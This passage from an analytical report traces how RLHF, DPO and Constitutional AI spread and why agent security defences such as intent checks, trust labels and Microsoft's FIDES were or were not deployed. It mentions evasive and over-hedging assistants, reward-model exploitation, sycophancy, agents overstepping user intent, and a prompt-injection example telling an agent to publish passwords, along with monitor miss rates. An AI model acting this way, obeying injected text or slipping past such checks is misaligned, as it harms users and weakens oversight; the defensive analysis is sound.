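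The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to the ones people compared. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty and optimised harder against an early reward model, people's ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general requests from OpenAI's customers. They started from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that continued text well but often failed to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine responses. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples,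 then used the rankings for RLHF, and named the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 also received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Imitating the examples accounted for some of this gain. The rankings and reinforcement learning also added a good deal, since InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size that had learned only from the examples.

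RLHF for the largest model used about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3 (60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640). It initially made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text reversed most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax" and warn that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

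The results on safety were less impressive. On tasks that required answers based only on supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, but no less without that request, and more when the prompt asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. The team had told contractors to put helpfulness first when they ranked responses for training, and InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions.

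ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model had finished training early that year. In its announcement, OpenAI said RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs.

### Removing the reinforcement learning

OpenAI trained both InstructGPT and ChatGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that is hard to run. Engineers have to manage the model being trained, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and often a fourth network that estimates future reward. The model being trained must also keep generating new text for the reward model to score, and training can become unstable.

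Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid most of this. They began with the fact that the best trade-off multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Z is extremely expensive to compute because it covers every possible response, but it is the same for any two responses to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities for the preferred response *w* and the rejected response *l*:

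loss = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π_start(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_start(l|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has so far doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.14, which predicts a 53% preference. To imply a gap of 1, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That sounds extreme, but a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If the preferred response has 100 of them, making each about 10.5% more likely is enough.

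Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training, so an engineer who can do ordinary supervised training can also do DPO, using a file of comparisons instead of a file of examples.

On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 judged DPO's outputs better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. A team with more experience of PPO might have closed these small leads, and the largest model in the experiments had only 6 billion parameters. But DPO could spread without being better than PPO, because it did about as well with far less work, which improved what Rogers called simplicity and trialability.

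### Open data and libraries

Rafailov and colleagues, most of whom worked at Stanford University, also used material that others had released for free. It included OpenAI's summary comparisons, 170,000 conversations from Anthropic labeled with people's preferences, and a starting model from an open-source group. This let them test an alternative to a leading company's method without paying for thousands of hours of comparisons.

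Software then put both methods within reach of people who had never read the papers. The most widely downloaded library is TRL, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library covers more than 75 post-training methods. The announcement compares it with several alternatives, including these:

| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars |
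|---|---:|---:|
| TRL | 3,000,000 | 17,800 |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 |

Another index, ecosyste.ms' *trl*, lists 2.4 million downloads in a month for an earlier version. Neither figure is the number of users, because one engineer's automated tests can download a library hundreds of times, while a company that keeps its own copy may download it once. The two measures in the table also give conflicting results, since LLaMA-Factory has nearly four times as many stars as TRL but less than 1% of its downloads.

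Many downloads of TRL will also be for supervised training, which needs no human comparisons. But two popular tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, run on top of TRL, so some people use it without knowing. The figures show that post-training software is very widely used, but not how much of that use is RLHF or relates to safety.

### AI feedback in place of human feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from a language model. Their earlier assistant had learned to dodge difficult questions because contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They wanted one that would refuse such requests but explain why. They also wanted its rules to be readable, since nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of individual preferences.

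The team wrote roughly ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and trained the model in two stages. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to one of the principles and rewrote it. In one example, the model recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, then advises against it. The team repeated this process with randomly chosen principles and trained a model on the rewritten answers.

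In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human judgments about harm, but people still compared responses for helpfulness. The team trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons, then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

At a given level of helpfulness, contractors rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm. The test favoured the new method, because contractors were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and Bai and colleagues had trained the assistant to be less evasive. The method more clearly saved labour, since developers could change the assistant's behaviour by editing a principle and generating new comparisons instead of paying people for another round. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating these decisions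 may make them harder to see.

### Post-training in 2026

A developer in 2026 can combine several kinds of post-training. TRL's stable methods, which Hugging Face commits to keeping compatible, are supervised training on examples, reward modelling, DPO, and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO. A later release, described in PyPI's *TRL*, adds distillation, which trains one model to match another's predictions. PPO, the algorithm used to train ChatGPT, is still available but not on the stable list.

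The largest recent change is the source of the reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so developers don't need people's opinions or a reward model trained on them. With GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If one attempt in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. If all four fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

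Automatic checks prevent a model from scoring well by persuading a human rater, but it can still exploit a badly written check, much as the Pong player exploited its reward model. Hugging Face plans to have TRL warn users when a model seems to be exploiting a check. Human and AI preferences remain useful where no program can judge the answer, as with tone, advice or whether to refuse a request.

### Why it spread

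The most obvious explanation for RLHF's adoption is that it made products better. InstructGPT's results support this, and anyone who tried the model could see the improvement. But people disagree about how much of it required reinforcement learning. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano wrote that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's success more to its conversational design, its easy access and the public not having known what language models could do than to reinforcement learning.

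Commenters on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* looked for natural experiments. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning (PPO) with a reward model. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest. The two models may have differed in other ways, however. Both also learned from human ratings, so the comparison concerns the value of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback as a whole.

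One commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically after its launch in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that it had not gone through RLHF, but another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Neither case can settle the question. The 73% win rate in the InstructGPT paper is better evidence that RLHF added something beyond imitation, though it measures paid contractors' preferences, not commercial success.

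RLHF was expensive and awkward when OpenAI adopted it, and DPO did not appear until six months after ChatGPT, so ease of use cannot explain OpenAI's choice. Work on the TRL library began before April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so a library alone was not enough to make RLHF standard. Cheaper methods and free data do help explain why universities and smaller companies without teams of contractors later began training models on preferences.

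Where the researchers worked mattered most at the beginning. Christiano was at OpenAI when he led the 2017 project, and he recalls that an early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. The team kept going for years, with engineers to build the software and access to OpenAI's increasingly capable models. Four of the nine people who wrote the summarisation paper also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and several of the InstructGPT researchers worked on ChatGPT. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later worked on Constitutional AI at Anthropic. The method spread largely through the people who had developed it, and they did not need to persuade strangers to read a paper.

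Working at a company that built AI systems was not enough to get a safety method into products, though. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper were at DeepMind, which Google owned, yet OpenAI was first with a mass-market product. Christiano and others at OpenAI were also interested in more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers. Christiano expected these methods to start working with much smaller models than they did. Of the safety methods the OpenAI group had in mind, the one that reached customers was the one that already made models more useful.

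Insiders most likely got RLHF into its first products because it improved them. Competition after ChatGPT then seems to have brought it to other large companies, and simpler methods and open software seem to have brought it to everyone else. This account rests on a single case, chosen because the method succeeded. A fair test would also count useful methods that insiders developed but their companies never shipped.

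### Whether the spread helped safety

Christiano defends the research mainly as a first step. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in later problems, such as how people can supervise a system whose answers they can't judge. He argues that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study these problems, and that debate and other proposals for supervising more capable systems use the same components.

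Christiano's critics mainly object that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. One commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano first called this unreasonable. He said he would probably agree after learning that the commenter put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2% to 5%.

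They still differed on the consequences. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while the commenter thought 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses cover the whole product, and RLHF was one part of it. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up advanced AI by a few days. The commenter worried at least as much about the number of companies competing, which these estimates don't measure.

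Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if companies would not have, the researchers did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something earlier has value even if it would have happened anyway, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma is too simple, but timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits. If the research brought RLHF forward by a year, it also brought forward the commercial boom, and the net effect depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

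The effect on the safety of products is also mixed. A model that makes up information half as often is better for each user, but the total number of fabrications still rises if people use it more than twice as much. RLHF also introduces faults, because a model learns whatever raters reward, including their mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers' preference for longer answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward humility.

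Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, could arise in the same way if raters favour responses that agree with them. In the tests by Ren and colleagues described earlier, more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the models differed in much more than their exposure to human feedback. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF would be a better test. Users may find flattery harder to notice than length or hedging, and may rate a model more highly for it.

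### The technique without the concern

Some of the later work that made the technique easier to use pays much less attention to the worry that led to the 2017 paper. Rafailov and colleagues briefly mention safety as one reason to control a model's behaviour, but their experiments measure how much people or GPT-4 like the responses. In announcing TRL 1.0, Hugging Face discusses stability, ease of use and the pace of new methods, but not the risks of advanced AI. That is reasonable for a software announcement, but someone who learns post-training from the library will learn the method without the argument for it.

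Well after RLHF had become standard, a third of the experts in Field's survey had at most heard of the alignment problem. Some of them may never have trained a language model, but RLHF had clearly become popular without its original purpose becoming common knowledge.

Christiano himself does not think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He thinks researchers should justify each project by the failure it addresses, such as models withholding relevant information or giving wrong answers that people cannot recognize as wrong. By that standard, work on a preference-training method that only makes a chatbot more pleasant is ordinary product research, even if its developers call it alignment.

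## Security defences that were published but rarely deployed

Researchers have published hundreds of security defences for machine-learning systems since the mid-2010s, but there is little public evidence that companies use many of them. RLHF made chatbots better at what customers wanted, whereas most security defences make a system less accurate, slower or less convenient, even if no attacker ever appears.

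### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, traces the problem in image recognition to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. A barely noticeable change to an image can make a model label a cat as a dog. Stickers or patterns on real objects can have similar effects, which is more serious for a self-driving car.

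Tiny changes to an image can have large effects because an image contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture a dog if the total is above zero. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and an attacker moves every number by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92. That could easily reverse the decision, although no single pixel looks different.

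The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains the model on altered inputs. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and ε the largest alteration allowed. L measures how wrong the model is, and θ are the model's parameters. The inner maximisation finds the alteration that makes the current model most wrong. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to minimise the average error on these worst cases.

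Finding the worst alteration exactly is too hard, so Madry and colleagues approximated it in seven small steps for each batch of photographs. Each step costs about as much as an ordinary training step, which makes training roughly eight times as expensive. The model also became less accurate on normal images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their larger network gave these results:

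| Training method | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. It lowers accuracy by 7.9 points on normal images and raises it by 42.3 points on attacked ones. If *q* is the share of incoming images that are attacks, the defence reduces total errors only when 42.3*q* > 7.9(1 − *q*), or *q* > 15.7%. If an error on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as any other error, the threshold falls to about 1.8%. Later methods improved on these results, but a company that rarely sees an attack can still reasonably decide against the defence.

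A looser version of the idea has reached products. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, reports that Google trains its Gemini model on known attacks so that it learns to resist them. This training does not search for the worst case at every step, so it presumably takes less compute, but it is likely to work best on attacks that resemble the known ones.

### What companies told researchers

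In 2020, six years after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Many companies had not yet evaluated any defences.

Apruzzese and colleagues offered another explanation in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), whose title refers to the calculus that researchers use to find damaging alterations. The team examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and found that the attackers had used simple, low-effort methods that required no knowledge of the model's internals. A defence against the mathematically worst alteration may do little against such attackers, even if it works as intended.

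Newer surveys support part of this criticism. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) and found that the number of defences in an organisation depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and a different team compared the six most-studied attacks with the answers of 271 practitioners. They found that all six could occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that real attackers seldom have.

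These surveys may miss attacks that companies did not detect or chose not to report. Still, companies choose defences according to the threats they think they face, so they are unlikely to adopt one from a paper that assumes an attacker they don't expect.

### Why researchers publish so many attacks

Zhang argues that the academic literature also offers companies too few usable defences. Among the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research, Zhang found 644 that mainly presented attacks and 518 that mainly presented defences.

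The ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which reviews are included. Together, the reviews list 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40, with papers counted once for each review that cites them. The ratio falls to 1.10 without a review of attacks on models whose internals are hidden (172 attacks, 5 defences), and rises to 1.92 if a review of defences with mathematical guarantees (19 attacks, 162 defences) is excluded instead.

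Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives. An attack paper has to break only one system, often under favourable conditions, and every new model provides a new target. Reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks on many models without making the models much less useful. The counts from security conferences and journals fit this account, with 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers. The counts from AI venues fit it less well, at 332 and 297, and three of the largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Machine-learning researchers seem to have no great difficulty publishing defences in their usual venues.

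These reviews alone cover more than 500 defence papers, so a shortage of papers cannot be the main reason for low uptake. Reliability is a more serious problem. In a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, all eight defences tested for language-model agents failed against attackers who adapted to them. Zhan also acknowledges that many defences slow a system down or require new hardware or workflows. Engineering work may be more useful for these defences than another paper.

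### A comparison of 21 agent products

The most direct recent comparison of papers and products concerns agents, which are language models that can act by running commands, editing files or using websites. Any web page an agent reads could contain a prompt injection. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. The systems included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. Wang and colleagues sorted the defences into five categories:

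| Defence | How it works | Papers | Systems (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scope limits | The user sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | The agent asks before taking an action | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies | A person writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labels | Data carries a label that limits what the agent may do with it | 8 | 0 | 0 |
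| Intent anchoring | Software checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that researchers study the last two categories most, but their own counts do not support this. Written policies have 13 papers, as many as trust labels and intent anchoring combined, and approval has as many as intent anchoring.

Even within the popular categories, products differ from the published designs. None of the 13 policy papers relies on ordinary users to write the rules, and most use a separate program to enforce them. In several products, users write rules in plain English and the agent's own model is supposed to follow them, so an attack that misleads the model can also make it ignore the rules. RTBAS, a published system, asks for approval only when an action looks risky. Wang and colleagues report that it stopped every targeted attack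 in its tests and reduced usefulness by only 2%. None of the 15 products that ask for approval had adopted it.

### Whether industry's choice shows what works

Wang and colleagues call the 21 products a natural experiment. They argue that companies working independently all kept people involved because they had learned from experience that this was more reliable than full automation.

The data cannot establish why companies rarely deployed some published defences. Wang and colleagues read public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, but did not interview the product teams or compare how often each defence prevented harm. Approval prompts are familiar and fairly easy to build, so companies may have chosen them without evidence that they worked best. Wang and colleagues argue that people approve prompts without thinking and that limits on an agent's access tend to loosen over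 time. If they are right, wide adoption of a defence is weak evidence that it works.

The defences may also be too new to have been widely deployed. All 13 papers on trust labels and intent anchoring date from 2024 or later, and three are from 2026. Even RLHF took five years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, so a defence's absence from products a year or two after publication is weak evidence that companies will never use it.

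The numbers are also small. If 10% of all agent products used intent anchoring, a random sample of 21 would contain none of them about 11% of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). This is only a rough guide, because Wang and colleagues chose widely used products rather than a random sample, but it suggests that other products could use intent anchoring even though none of the 21 did. The count of papers is no more reliable, since a handful of new ones could double a category with five.

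Companies may also use defences without telling anyone. Zhang points out that companies have good reasons to keep their defences private, whereas researchers build careers by publishing attacks. The literature can therefore make industry look less protected than it is. Wang and colleagues accept that their count could miss undisclosed defences, and they knowingly excluded at least one, Salesforce's labelling of data inside its agent platform, because users cannot see the labels. Their result of zero out of 21 therefore means that none of the products offered trust labels to users, but it does not rule out internal use.

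Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the absence of intent anchoring. Companies that built automated checks on their agents in 2026 published detailed descriptions and test results, because customers want to know that an agent is safe to run unsupervised.

### Automated checks released in 2026

Several of the 21 systems now have features that belong in the two empty categories. Anthropic introduced one such feature just before the April cut-off, on March 24 according to Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. The feature, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, makes permission decisions on the user's behalf and was first released as a preview for Team plan customers.

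Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The second model checks whether the user authorised the action. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" of a code project does not authorise deleting copies on a shared server. This check closely matches Wang and colleagues' definition of intent anchoring, although they may have disregarded a preview or treated the check as a form of approval.

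OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in late April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that assesses the user's intent when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes Cursor's version, which checks whether the user's request justifies the action.

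| Product among the 21 | Defence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Check against user intent | Default on several plans since August 14, 2026 |
| Codex | Check against user intent | Optional mode, released in April 2026 |
| Cursor | Check against user intent | Default for new users |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Trust labels | Experimental, released in May 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Trust labels | Experimental, off unless the user enables it |

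In a new count, at least three of the 21 systems would therefore have intent anchoring and at least two would have trust labels. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also has a setting named after Conseca, one of the policy papers that Wang and colleagues listed as undeployed. The setting generates security rules from the user's request and is off by default. Chrome, which was not among the 21, has had a comparable check since Google announced its "User Alignment Critic" in December 2025.

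People are still involved. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends careful human review of changes to important infrastructure. But some deployed systems now rely on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, so Wang and colleagues' statement that none do is out of date.

### What the checks catch

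The companies replaced approval prompts mainly because people had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one of the prompts they saw with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

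The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it contradicts the idea that approval prompts became standard because they were more reliable.

The check does less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic could have caught more by accepting more false alarms. The check's fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real mistakes. A slower second stage reviews the blocked actions, which lowers the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%.

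Companies accept weaker protection because people switch off a defence that constantly interrupts them. OpenAI made the same choice when it tuned an automated code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss somewhat more faults. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users had avoided approval prompts by allowing every command that began with "python", which permits almost anything. A weaker check that people leave on can protect them better than a strict one they bypass, but this effect does not show up in a paper that reports only the share of attacks stopped.

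An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs shows why adoption is a poor measure of added safety. Testers made 720 prompt-injection attempts, consisting of 72 scenarios repeated ten times:

| System | Attacks that succeeded without the check | With the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

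The check in Codex prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Claude Code had the better result, but its check had almost nothing to prevent because the models already resisted nearly every attack on their own. The attacks had been designed against an older Claude model, and the test didn't cover either product's own browser extension. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI has since updated its check.

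It is hard to tell how much published defences influenced these products, but Google is explicit about the connection. Parker writes that the Chrome critic was partly inspired by CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper and one of the eight on trust labels. Berschadski (2026) repeats the credit in *Future Mode Part 2*. Chrome adopted CaMeL's idea of keeping a trusted model away from untrusted web content, but used that model to check the user's intent. A defence can thus influence a product without being deployed in its published form, and counting only deployments of the original mechanism will miss that influence.

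Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor do not name any of the five papers on intent anchoring in their accounts. Anthropic says it tuned its check to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from internal testing. Much of the academic work starts with an attacker rather than with observed failures.

### FIDES, from paper to product

FIDES, a system of trust labels, is the clearest example of a published defence that shipped. Costa, Köpf and colleagues described it in May 2025 in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Microsoft announced its release in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on May 20, 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. About a month earlier, Wang and colleagues had counted the FIDES paper among those with no deployment.

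FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trustworthy and another for who may see it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the most restrictive labels. Before the agent uses a tool, an ordinary program compares the labels with the tool's rules, so the decision to allow the call does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports, one of which contains a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. The model may follow the instruction and open the file. But the file is labelled private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public information, so the program blocks the post or asks a person to decide.

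The labels can also list individual readers. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people who were allowed to read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into the original email, the first set would include Marco, and the agent could send the reply without asking.

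As with RLHF, the inventors helped put their own method into use, so they did not have to persuade outsiders to adopt it. Shruti Tople of Microsoft co-wrote both the paper and the announcement of its release, and her co-authors Boris Köpf and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin led the work of building the labels into agents. Microsoft also promotes FIDES as a way for agents to do more without stopping for approval, the same benefit that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor emphasise for their own checks. Companies seem to have found agent security easier to ship once it saved users time.

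FIDES is still an experimental feature that developers must choose to turn on. They also have to label their data sources, and the system treats any tool they forget to label as trusted and public. Once untrusted text enters a session, the system treats everything afterwards as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. This can block legitimate work. The version in GitHub Copilot CLI covers only some tools. FIDES went from a paper to a product within a year, but Microsoft has published no figures on how many developers use it, so it is unclear whether it has made many agents safer.

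## How product teams take up fairness, explanation and documentation tools

Public documentation shows which defences a company offers, but not what its engineers do with them. Researchers have studied everyday use much more closely for responsible-AI tools that test a system for unfairness, explain its predictions or record how its developers built it. Silva and Oduro would class most of this work as ethics or reliability rather than safety, but it is the best available evidence of what ordinary product teams do with published methods.

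A fairness toolkit is a software library, usually free, that calculates how a model's results differ between groups of people. It also offers ways to reduce the differences by adjusting the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's decisions. Two of the best-known toolkits are Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360).

Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose a lending model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying and one applicant 35%. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the 25-point gap among the inputs, for instance −20 for existing debt, −10 for a short work history and +5 for income. These numbers show what the model relied on, but not whether a short work history is a good reason to refuse someone a loan.

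### A review of 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) brought the evidence together in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners. The earliest date from 2019, and 107 of them appeared between 2023 and August 2025, when the search ended. Some studies used more than one method:

| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
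|---|---:|---:|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Observing people at work (contextual inquiry) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers, and very little of it can establish causes. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. The number that included Americans is unclear, because Deng and colleagues give the share as about 80% in one place and 38% in another.

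All nine reviewers know the subject very well, but they were partly assessing their own work, because all of them had published studies that met the review's inclusion criteria. Five work at Microsoft Research, and one co-wrote the technical report on Fairlearn.

### From unfamiliar to routine

In studies before 2022, many participants had never used a fairness or explanation toolkit, and some had not heard of one. Developers discovered biases by chance or discussed them informally, and many did no fairness testing. Since 2023, practitioners have more often described using toolkits to audit products and adapting them to their own work. In a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, fairness specialists had built dedicated testing pipelines. German engineers interviewed by Habiba and colleagues customised the output of SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to show the features their clients and managers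 cared about.

Some of this apparent change may come from whom the researchers recruited. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and a different team watched practitioners try Fairlearn and AIF360. The review cites this study as part of its evidence that practitioners used to be unfamiliar with fairness toolkits, but the team accepted only people who had never used one.

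The review also cites *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers. Voria and colleagues recruited 181 survey respondents through an online platform and gave priority to those who already knew fairness toolkits well, so comparing the two studies would make use appear to rise steeply even if nothing had changed in industry.

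The survey is more useful for explaining why people adopt toolkits. Respondents who expected a toolkit to help them in their job were more likely to intend to use one, which fits what Rogers called relative advantage. Habit predicted both intention and reported use, but the link between habit and use is close to circular, since habits form through repeated use.

Differences in recruitment can make toolkit use appear to change between samples, even when nobody selects people for their experience. Suppose 60% of engineers at companies with a fairness programme use a toolkit, compared with 10% elsewhere. If one-fifth of an early sample works at such companies, overall use is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If seven-tenths of a later sample does, overall use is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Reported use more than doubles even though no engineer has changed what they do.

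*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the second round included 26 practitioners from the first. These practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whether or not they had much experience of ethics work themselves.

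That is better evidence of growing awareness than a comparison of two unrelated samples, but it cannot isolate the cause, because ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and everyone interviewed had gained three years' experience. It also concerns attitudes rather than toolkit use. Several independent teams have described regular toolkit use since 2023, so use has probably increased, but we don't know by how much.

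### When a system passes one fairness test and fails another

Using a toolkit does not guarantee a fairer system. Deng and colleagues report that in more than 120 of the 161 studies, even practitioners responsible for this kind of work often lacked the expertise to do it well. Many did not understand the differences between common fairness metrics, although the same system can be fair by one metric and unfair by another.

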